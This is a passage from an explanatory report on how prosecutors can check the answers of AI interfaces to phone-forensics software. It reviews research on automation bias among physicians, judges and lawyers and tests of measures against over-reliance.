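| 300 | 1 | about 310 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 59 | 84% |
| 1,650 | 0 | 36 | 90% |

To show 90% recall, she must show that the search missed no more than about 36 messages, or one in 550 of those it didn't flag. At ten seconds a message, reading 300 takes 50 minutes and reading 1,650 takes more than four and a half hours. The longer check may be reasonable before a murder trial but not for every charging decision.

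The sample has to be random, because the first 300 messages on the list may all come from the same month or conversation. A message like "Outside now" looks irrelevant on its own, so she also needs to see enough of each conversation to judge the message. Even then, the sample covers only messages that the forensic software decoded.

Sampling is also unlikely to find a single important message. If the search missed the only message that clears the accused, a random sample of 300 has a 1.5% chance of including it (300 / 19,600), and a sample of 1,650 has only an 8% chance. When a short period matters most, such as the hour before the robbery, the prosecutor would do better to read everything on the phone from that hour.

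### Sampling in electronic disclosure

Lawyers in large civil cases already check software's results by reading a random sample. Each side may have to disclose relevant documents from a collection of millions, so lawyers use software to pick out those likely to be relevant, a process called *technology-assisted review*. They can then read a random sample of the rejected documents, known as an elusion test, to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. If the number is too high, they continue searching.

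Williams explains that this works because the collection is fixed and each document is either responsive to the request or not. Recall can therefore be defined as the share of responsive documents that the search found. The same is true of a phone search once the prosecutor has decided what counts as relevant.

Random sampling can't show whether a single written conclusion has left something out. Suppose the interface produces the sentence "The messages indicate that A and B planned the robbery together." It may have left out the calendar entry, an innocent explanation for the van, or a reason to doubt who was using B's phone. Nobody can list everything the sentence might have mentioned and draw 300 items at random. Checking 300 other summaries could show how often the tool leaves things out, which would help an office decide whether to adopt it, but wouldn't show whether this summary is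 complete.

The prosecutor can still check the searches behind the conclusion. She can ask which messages the software treated as evidence of planning, then sample the rest of the conversations between A and B to test whether it found the relevant ones. These checks don't show whether the conclusion is a fair reading of the messages, so she has to read them and decide for herself.

### When a question needs the examiner

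An examiner can find errors that the other checks can't. She can inspect the raw data and compare the software's output with another program's, and she may be able to confirm that B used the number ending in 0103. But if she only reruns the same software, she may reproduce its mistakes. She can't recover data that the phone has overwritten, and she may not realise that a message about a van matters unless the prosecutor tells her about the case.

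The examiner should check any "no" from the software that will decide something important. Before a prosecutor tells the defence that a phone holds nothing in the accused's favour, or tells a court that two people were never in contact, somebody needs to establish which data the software could read. The examiner should also check the answer when the case depends on a deleted message, an exact time, a location or a match between faces, because the result may involve a reconstruction or an error radius that the interface didn't report.

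Some questions have no answer in the data. A phone's records may show that someone sent a message from it at 8:10 p.m. without showing who was holding it. *Query Carefully* (2025) warns that people who don't know SQL may misinterpret results when a system doesn't recognise such a question as unanswerable. If the prosecutor can't say what kind of record would answer her question, she should ask the examiner whether one exists.

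A failed check is another reason to call the examiner. A check fails if the interface can't show its filters, the original search misses a message she knows is on the phone, or two wordings give different answers that the records don't explain. Trying more wordings until the answers agree won't solve the problem, because the software may repeat the same mistake. She should send the examiner the original question, each answer and any missing item, so that the examiner can trace the fault instead of starting again.

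## How often professionals follow wrong AI output

All these checks depend on someone making them and rejecting any answer that fails. Most research on how often professionals reject wrong output has been in medicine, where researchers can compare a physician's answer with a known diagnosis. There is less evidence about lawyers and judges, and most of it concerns risk scores and other simple algorithms.

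### Two measures of reliance

Suppose a prosecutor reads 100 messages and decides which are about drugs. She then sees the software's label for each message and can change her answers. If her number of correct answers rises from 70 to 80, she may have corrected ten mistakes and made no new ones. Or she may have corrected 25 mistakes and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. The total is the same, but in the second case the software's wrong labels led her to make 15 errors she had avoided on her own.

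Two rates tell these cases apart. The *correction rate* is the share of her own errors that she fixes when the software is right, and the *resistance rate* is the share of her own right answers that she keeps when the software is wrong:

correction rate = (errors corrected after right advice) / (cases where she was wrong and the advice was right)

resistance rate = (right answers kept after wrong advice) / (cases where she was right and the advice was wrong)

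The research literature calls the correction rate *relative AI reliance* and the resistance rate *relative self-reliance*. Both would be 100% if reliance were perfectly appropriate. A prosecutor who accepts every label has a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and one who ignores every label has the reverse.

Nobody can calculate either rate unless the prosecutor commits to an answer before she sees the software's. The rates also leave out cases where she and the software are both wrong.

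### Physicians given right and wrong answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own. Nobody told them that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

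Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The correction rate was 64.3% (second row) and the resistance rate was 64.6% (third row). Chanda and colleagues point out that blind deference would have brought the resistance rate close to zero, so the physicians were using some judgment. But they gave up more than a third of their right answers when CORA disagreed.

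CORA was correct in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers. They rejected correct advice 61 times and abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice only 17 times. However, the software caused only the second kind of mistake, since a physician who rejects correct advice does no worse than without the software.

The physicians' view of the citations made a large difference:

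| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance rate | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians abandoned 15 of their 23 correct answers if its citations looked supportive, but almost always kept their correct answers if the citations looked unhelpful.

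That second result, 34.8%, is the most worrying in the study, but it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53%. The researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the wrong answer might have rated its citations more generously, in which case the citations hadn't changed her mind.

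Trusting an answer with supportive-looking citations was also reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other questions. But when an answer was wrong, such citations made it harder to reject.

This suggests that opening the cited records may not be enough. The physicians saw the cited passages with relevant sentences highlighted, and had to rate each passage before giving a final answer. But a passage can be about the right disease without establishing the diagnosis, just as "Still on for Saturday?" doesn't show that B agreed to a robbery. A prosecutor who opens the message to confirm that it exists may not ask whether it proves the claim.

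Some of the rise in accuracy may have come from physicians taking a second look at their answers, because the study had no comparison group that did so without CORA or with an ordinary textbook.

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested the effect of wrong advice more directly. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference material. Half received the original recommendations, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises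 medical research.

| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are too large to attribute to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the first is 8.3 to 19.7 points. The differences are averages over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

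Random assignment makes this trial much stronger evidence that wrong advice caused the errors than the CORA citation results are. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better alone. It also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. The physicians didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so Qazi and colleagues couldn't tell how many abandoned a right answer and how many never had one.

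### Why the same mistakes can look rare or common

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate for each image. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of the 560 assessments they replaced a right judgment with a wrong one after inaccurate AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review of medical research found rates of 6% to 11%.

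This 7% is a share of all the pathology assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 35% of right answers that physicians abandoned when CORA was wrong. As a share of all assessments, the CORA figure is 17 of 736, or 2.3%.

To estimate how many of its decisions a tool will spoil, an office needs the share of all decisions in which people followed wrong output. That share depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong, so a figure from a test of an accurate tool may be far too low for a less accurate one. The office also needs the resistance rate if it wants to know how much protection a human reviewer gives once the tool has made a mistake.

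The two reliance rates can also show when assistance does more harm than good:

change in accuracy = P(user wrong, tool right) × correction rate − P(user right, tool wrong) × (1 − resistance rate)

Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to the user's, and users have the same two rates as the physicians in the CORA study. For every 100 questions:

| User's right answers alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right answers with the tool |
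|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 21.9 | 3.2 | 78.7 |
| 95 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 92.7 |

The weaker user gains almost 19 right answers, while the stronger one loses about two. In practice, skilled people probably resist wrong advice more often, which would reduce or remove the loss. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. But a prosecutor who reads messages very well has little to gain from a tool that is worse at it, and she can lose accuracy even if she rejects most of its mistakes.

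Rosbach and colleagues also imposed a time limit on half the images. The limit didn't make the experts abandon correct judgments more often, but when they did abandon them, their new estimates were further from the truth. Their estimates also moved closer to the AI's overall under time pressure. Across the experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate. An expert who first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50% would typically have ended up a little below 40%.

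The researchers call this *anchoring*, giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. However, averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, particularly when both are about equally accurate. The 7% of spoiled judgments is clearer evidence of a problem, although some of it may reflect ordinary variation. People don't always give the same answer when they estimate the same percentage two weeks apart, even without advice.

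### What police and lawyers say, and what they do

People who work in criminal justice often say they distrust algorithms. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025), Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues tested whether this distrust affects these professionals' decisions. In late 2022, they surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including police officers, paralegals, lawyers, law students and judges. In three experiments, participants received advice about a hypothetical case from an algorithm or a human source.

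| Decision | How much participants used the algorithm's advice |
|---|---|
| Forecasting whether someone will reoffend | More than advice from peers or an experienced judge |
| Issuing a warrant based on a face match | More than information from an eyewitness or anonymous informant |
| Choosing a sentence | As much as advice from a judge, but less than advice from a prosecutor or experienced probation officer |

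Participants said they were sceptical of algorithms but still used the advice. This is another reason to be careful with surveys in which lawyers describe their own caution, such as Turner's. Someone can sincerely distrust AI in general and still follow a particular answer that looks useful.

The face-matching result is especially relevant to forensic tools. A police officer who gives a match more weight than an eyewitness may be making a serious mistake, because a large database contains many lookalikes. But eyewitnesses are often wrong too, and a good algorithm may deserve more weight than a poor witness. Kennedy and colleagues compared how much people used advice from different sources. They didn't measure how often people followed wrong advice, so their findings show that people are willing to rely on algorithms but don't give a rate of over-reliance.

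The experiments also provide little evidence about language models, because the survey ended on 12 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A written answer with links to messages may persuade people more than an algorithm's recommendation, or it may make errors easier to notice. Also, not all of the participants were criminal lawyers.

### Judges and risk scores

The best evidence from real court decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. When someone is arrested there, a judge decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula combines these scores with other information to recommend release or cash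 bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the assessment.

They counted it as an error to require cash bail from someone who would have caused no problem if released, or to release someone who went on to miss court or commit a crime. Nobody can observe what a person required to post cash bail would have done if released without it. But because assessments were provided in randomly chosen cases, the researchers could still estimate how much error rates differed between cases with and without one.

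In this trial, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge went against them in slightly more than 30% of cases, and agreed with them about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them. When a recommendation differed from the judge's decision, it was usually harsher. Following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than leaving the decisions to the judge.

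*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". It describes the Wisconsin trial, with 1,891 cases, as reasonably large for the effects being studied. Studies elsewhere also found that judges frequently overrode risk scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. That influence should have grown if judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves.

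A high override rate is good evidence that judges don't accept whatever a computer recommends, but it doesn't establish that they reject the right recommendations. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm by overriding it. Others did worse, partly because they tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct. A high override rate can therefore come from good judgment, poor judgment or a general dislike of the tool.

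Risk scores also differ from natural-language interfaces in ways that could affect reliance. A judge who receives a score already knows how to make a bail decision and has the defendant and the lawyers in front of her. A prosecutor who asks what a phone contains may have no other information about its contents. She also receives a written account that appears to include its own evidence. This could make her more likely to rely on it, since the physicians who saw citations that seemed to support a wrong answer became much less likely to resist it.

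### Trials of language models in legal work

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to complete legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the least skilled students benefited most, possibly because they had more errors to correct.

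Newer tools did better. In a trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources before answering. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. In another trial, described in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI early in a legal task performed better later, even after the researchers took it away.

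The form of the output also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-generated highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the students' time by 30% without reducing the measured quality of their work. The summary by itself made no difference, and students were slower with both than with highlighting alone. Highlighting leaves the surrounding text visible, so readers can still notice what the software didn't mark, but the experiment didn't test whether students did.

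In the largest trial with legal professionals, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly gave some of 1,559 judges in Pakistan access to JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings. One group also received training designed for the tool. Districts with more judges in that group resolved more cases, an estimated 6.3% more at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of judges' writing appeared to improve a little.

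These results make it unlikely that the assistant caused a large, visible decline in the courts' work. But appeals are a poor way to detect factual errors that neither side noticed. The judges also used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and they were better able to check its output on those tasks than they would be to check output about the contents of a phone.

None of these trials was designed to measure how lawyers or judges respond to wrong answers. There appears to be no published experiment that gave practising lawyers, prosecutors or judges deliberately wrong output from a language model and counted how often they followed it, or that tested such errors in an interface to forensic software. An office therefore can't take a rate of over-reliance for these products from the existing literature.

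Court filings show that lawyers sometimes follow wrong AI output. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited numerous cases that didn't exist (Scientific American, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*).

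A thousand filings show that the problem extends beyond a few unusually careless people, but not how common it is. The count includes people representing themselves, and nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI without incident or contained errors that no one caught. A rising count could reflect more careless use, more use overall or better detection. It's also unclear from the filings whether people trusted the software too much or just didn't bother to check.

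### The case that automation bias is overstated

Many experiments on automation bias test people who have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examines whether this could explain why studies disagree. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where participants earn more by finishing quickly. Some participants had to predict whether a criminal would reoffend, a decision they would never make in their own work.

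Two more studies recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar tasks. Medical students, for example, labelled the topics of journal articles. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, three studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the effect in earlier research came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

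The explanation is plausible, and it fits the Wisconsin trial, in which a judge made familiar decisions with real consequences. But the review is small, and the studies it compares differed in many other ways. Those that found automation bias also tended to involve predictions about the future, which are harder to check. The review also counts nine studies with evidence of automation bias but then sorts ten into groups. It gives good reason to distrust estimates from online workers, but too little evidence to conclude that experts largely avoid automation bias.

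The results from the physicians in Pakistan are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this argument. Diagnosis was their job, they had trained for 20 hours, and they could ignore ChatGPT, but they still did much worse when its advice was flawed. The study may be weaker evidence because the patients were fictional, so the physicians had less at stake than in a hospital. They also faced errors in half the cases, far more than they would expect from a decent product. That error rate might have made them more suspicious, or it might have exposed them to more mistakes than they would meet in practice.

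AI assistance has improved clinicians' performance in some medical studies but not in others. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise reviews published in 2026 that found that, on average, clinicians assisted by language models outperformed unassisted clinicians on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied considerably, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. In one earlier trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations didn't prevent this. Rosbach and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of an incorrect judgment by 26%.

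Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies address different questions. The CORA study found that assistance can raise average accuracy while wrong advice causes serious harm in a minority of cases. Whether the overall effect is good depends on how often the tool is right when the user would have been wrong. Higher overall scores among assisted professionals therefore do not show that automation bias is weak, and the fact that some of them follow a tool's mistakes does not show that they should stop using it.

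The evidence suggests that physicians reject much of the wrong advice they receive, especially when the support for it looks poor, but follow enough of it that expert review can't be relied on to catch errors. Experts are probably more likely to follow wrong advice when it is a plausible written answer with apparent support than when it is a bare recommendation that conflicts with what they can see.

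### What carries over to a prosecutor

A prosecutor differs from these physicians because she is an expert in only part of the problem. Suppose the interface in the robbery case makes three claims:

- A's message "Can you get the van?" is legally relevant to whether he and B agreed to commit a robbery.
- "Outside now" refers to the shop.
- A's phone was at the shop at 9 p.m.

She is well equipped to judge the first claim because it is a question of law and evidence. She can judge the second by reading the conversation and comparing it with what witnesses have said. To judge the third, she needs to know how the phone estimated its position and whether the software left out the error radius, so her legal experience gives her little protection against a mistake.

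The physicians' resistance rate is a reasonable, though uncertain, guide to the first claim, but it is likely to be too optimistic for the third. The rate covers only people who already had the right answer, whereas the prosecutor usually asks whether A contacted B because she doesn't know. If the software wrongly answers no, she may have no answer of her own to compare it with.

The last row of the CORA breakdown may be closer to a prosecutor's position. In 44 decisions, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and none of the physicians then found the right answer. But the physicians were told not to consult colleagues or textbooks, so they had little chance of correcting the error. A prosecutor can open the phone's records, look for a message she knows is there, or ask an examiner. She might do considerably better than the physicians if she makes these checks.

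People with less experience also tend to rely more on advice. Rosbach and colleagues found this among pathologists and cite an older study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis after software gave a different one. A prosecutor with 20 years in court may be a beginner with location data. Her professional confidence could add to the risk if it leads her to think she would notice a technical mistake.

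There are also reasons to expect lawyers to do better than physicians in a test. A prosecutor knows that the defence may challenge her evidence, and she may have weeks before trial instead of a few minutes per question. Lawyers are also practised at arguing against claims that sound convincing. These advantages are greatest when the other side has the phone data and the time and money to examine it. They are much smaller when a defendant pleads guilty early or his lawyer relies on the same interface.

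The prosecutor's existing view of the case will probably affect which mistakes she catches. *Man and machine* lists experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. If the prosecutor suspects A, she may recheck the records when an answer wrongly places him in Milwaukee. But she may put an answer that wrongly places him at the shop straight into the charging document, because she expected it.

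## Measures against over-reliance and how well they work

Researchers have tested several ways to help people reject more wrong answers. The participants were mostly physicians or people recruited online, so the results indicate which measures are worth trying in a prosecutor's office, but not how much they would help there.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A prosecutor who reads the messages and writes down her own conclusion before seeing the software's can compare the two. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this order in two online experiments with Spanish-speaking members of the public, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

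In the first, 150 people judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed to the same conclusion. They rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and so did a supposed AI system, whose rating contradicted the witnesses in the last case. Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first.

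When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who hadn't yet seen its rating judged the case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. But most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating too. Of that group, 43.2% then settled on the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.26).

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating, while another 67 chose "medium", so the AI more often made people doubt clear evidence than believe the opposite. The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar outcome. People who first judged the cases on their own became less accurate after seeing a wrong rating. Only 31.3% of them then got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

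Deciding first therefore protects the first judgment much better than the final one. An office can still benefit if it keeps the first judgment on file. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third person should settle any disagreement between the human and the AI. In the robbery case, the prosecutor could read the conversation around "Can you get the van?" and note "probably moving flat" before she asks for a summary. If the summary treats the message as planning for a robbery, a colleague can compare the two readings. This takes reading time, and it doesn't work for questions she can't form a view on, such as whether a phone she hasn't searched contains a call to B.

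### Warnings about a particular answer

A general notice that AI makes mistakes does not help a prosecutor decide which answers to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation.

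According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendation it was rating.

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Random assignment makes this good evidence that the warnings helped, although the benefit could be anything from trivial to large. The physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so their effects can't be separated. The score combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it can't be used to work out how many more errors the physicians rejected.

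The traffic light may work less well in a forensic product. A model that reads a patient's symptoms can detect that a deliberately altered diagnosis doesn't fit them. But if three models rate the answer "A did not contact B", they may all be given the same empty search result, rate the answer as correct and turn the light green. A warning based on the search itself would be more useful. For example, the interface could show a red light whenever the phone contains an undecoded messaging app or a location has a radius of more than 100 metres. Ordinary software can apply these rules without another model's rating.

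### Pay and immediate feedback

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

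One of their experiments, with 450 people, tested whether incentives would make participants more careful. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's right answer after consulting it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
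| Solved the puzzle when the available chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the available chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved a puzzle with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected a faulty chatbot's wrong answers, but people still followed most of those answers. Even with both measures, they did much worse with the chatbot available than without one.

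Shaw and Nave's experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied only the pay in one of the studies in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which 114 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Those offered more money for a right answer followed fewer wrong suggestions, so pay probably explains at least part of Shaw and Nave's result.

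Prosecutors already have strong reasons to be right, but they usually lack feedback. An error may come to light months later or never, particularly if the software missed a message that nobody else finds. An office could provide feedback by having staff question a practice phone whose contents an examiner knows, then telling them after each decision whether they were right. Shaw and Nave gave feedback throughout their study, so it is unclear whether people would stay as careful after it stopped.

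Staff also need time to check the tool's answers. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second time limit reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles where a chatbot was available. The limit hurt performance whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

### Training and experience

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. In the earlier Pakistani trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed.

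People might learn more from encountering a mistake than from hearing about one. John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students how often they checked AI-generated citations against a legal database. On a scale of 1 to 5, students who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2, and those who had never come across any averaged 2.8. Most students (81.6%) knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

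The survey can't establish that encountering fabricated citations made students more careful, because students who check every citation will find more of the fabricated ones, which students who never check may have used without noticing. Students in later years might also both check more and have seen more mistakes. All the answers came from a convenience sample of students describing their own habits at a single point in time.

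A law school could test whether an exercise containing fabricated citations makes students more likely to check citations later. It could give the exercise to a randomly chosen half of its students, reveal the fabrications afterwards, and count how many citations each student in both halves looks up in an assignment a month later. The exercise needs few resources, so a prosecutor's office could reasonably use it before anyone has run such an experiment.

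Experience in the subject helps more clearly, but a large risk remains. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust in the product. A prosecutor could come to trust a forensic interface in the same way if its first few answers were correct.

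### When explanations help and when they mislead

Many interfaces explain their answers, on the assumption that people will notice a bad explanation. In many experiments, explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this was because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a text could read the AI's written explanation or just read the text.

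"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it and the risk that it is wrong. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions in easy mazes, but they reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, and did so more when they were easier to understand.

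This makes it possible to predict which explanations will help a prosecutor:

- **Easy to check:** "A's phone was probably within 1,500 metres of the shop," with the circle drawn on a map and a link to the record. She can see in seconds that the circle covers much more than the shop, which she couldn't have worked out from the phone's raw files.
- **Hard to check:** "The pattern of contact suggests joint planning," followed by three paragraphs of reasoning. To judge this, she has to read the messages, so the explanation saves her little work.
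- **Nearly impossible to check:** "I searched every call and message and found no contact." To confirm this, she would have to repeat the search.

An explanation can increase over-reliance if it makes an answer look well supported but no easier to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes raise trust in wrong recommendations. In the CORA study, citations that looked supportive may have had this effect on physicians.

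More detailed explanations did appear to help in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. The radiologists worked without AI or received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
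|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not statistically significant |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points, not statistically significant |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

The step-by-step group also scored 7.2 points higher than the group that received a diagnosis with little explanation. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. Its advice was right in one more case out of 20, which probably accounts for some of the 7.2 points. The difference also narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds (p = 0.08). Radiologists can judge a chain of medical reasoning, but a prosecutor reading a similar explanation of phone-mast data may only be able to judge whether it sounds sensible.

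### Chat, dashboards and visible evidence

Dashboards present data in charts and tables that stay on the screen, so users can notice things they didn't ask about. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a dashboard with a chat interface built on a language model. They randomly assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to use one or the other for three increasingly complex tasks, all based on the same simulated factory data.

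Average accuracy was 75.6% with chat and 73.0% with the dashboard, not a significant difference. Chat users found the work less demanding and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Chat's accuracy relative to the dashboard's also fell by about 11 percentage points between the simplest task and the hardest. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. Participants were no more willing to base a decision on the chat alone than on the dashboard alone.

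The experiment gives a reason to keep the data visible beside the chat, as Figliè and colleagues recommend, although it wasn't designed to test how people respond to wrong answers. In the robbery case, a timeline of everything on A's phone for 16 May would include the calendar entry about helping B move even if the written answer left it out, but the prosecutor would still have to notice it.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that answers food scientists' questions from a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases. Users see what the software retrieved before they see its answer. They can then trace a claim to the database entries behind it, check how the software interpreted each name in the question, correct a mistake and generate a new answer.

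The interface grew out of a small study of an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, for example, the software might detect "gout" but not "spinach", and the only sign of this was a missing row in a table. Participants tended to anchor on the answer, trust the tables too much and struggle to follow connections between entries.

Six people with experience in food science tried VArify. They inspected evidence before reading the answer and traced some discrepancies to their source. There was no comparison group or measured error rate, so the study shows that people can use the interface this way but not that it makes them more accurate. Users also have no way to notice a fact that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. The same limit applies to phone evidence. A prosecutor who had never heard of B's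 second phone could not notice that the retrieved evidence left it out.

### Rules an office can impose

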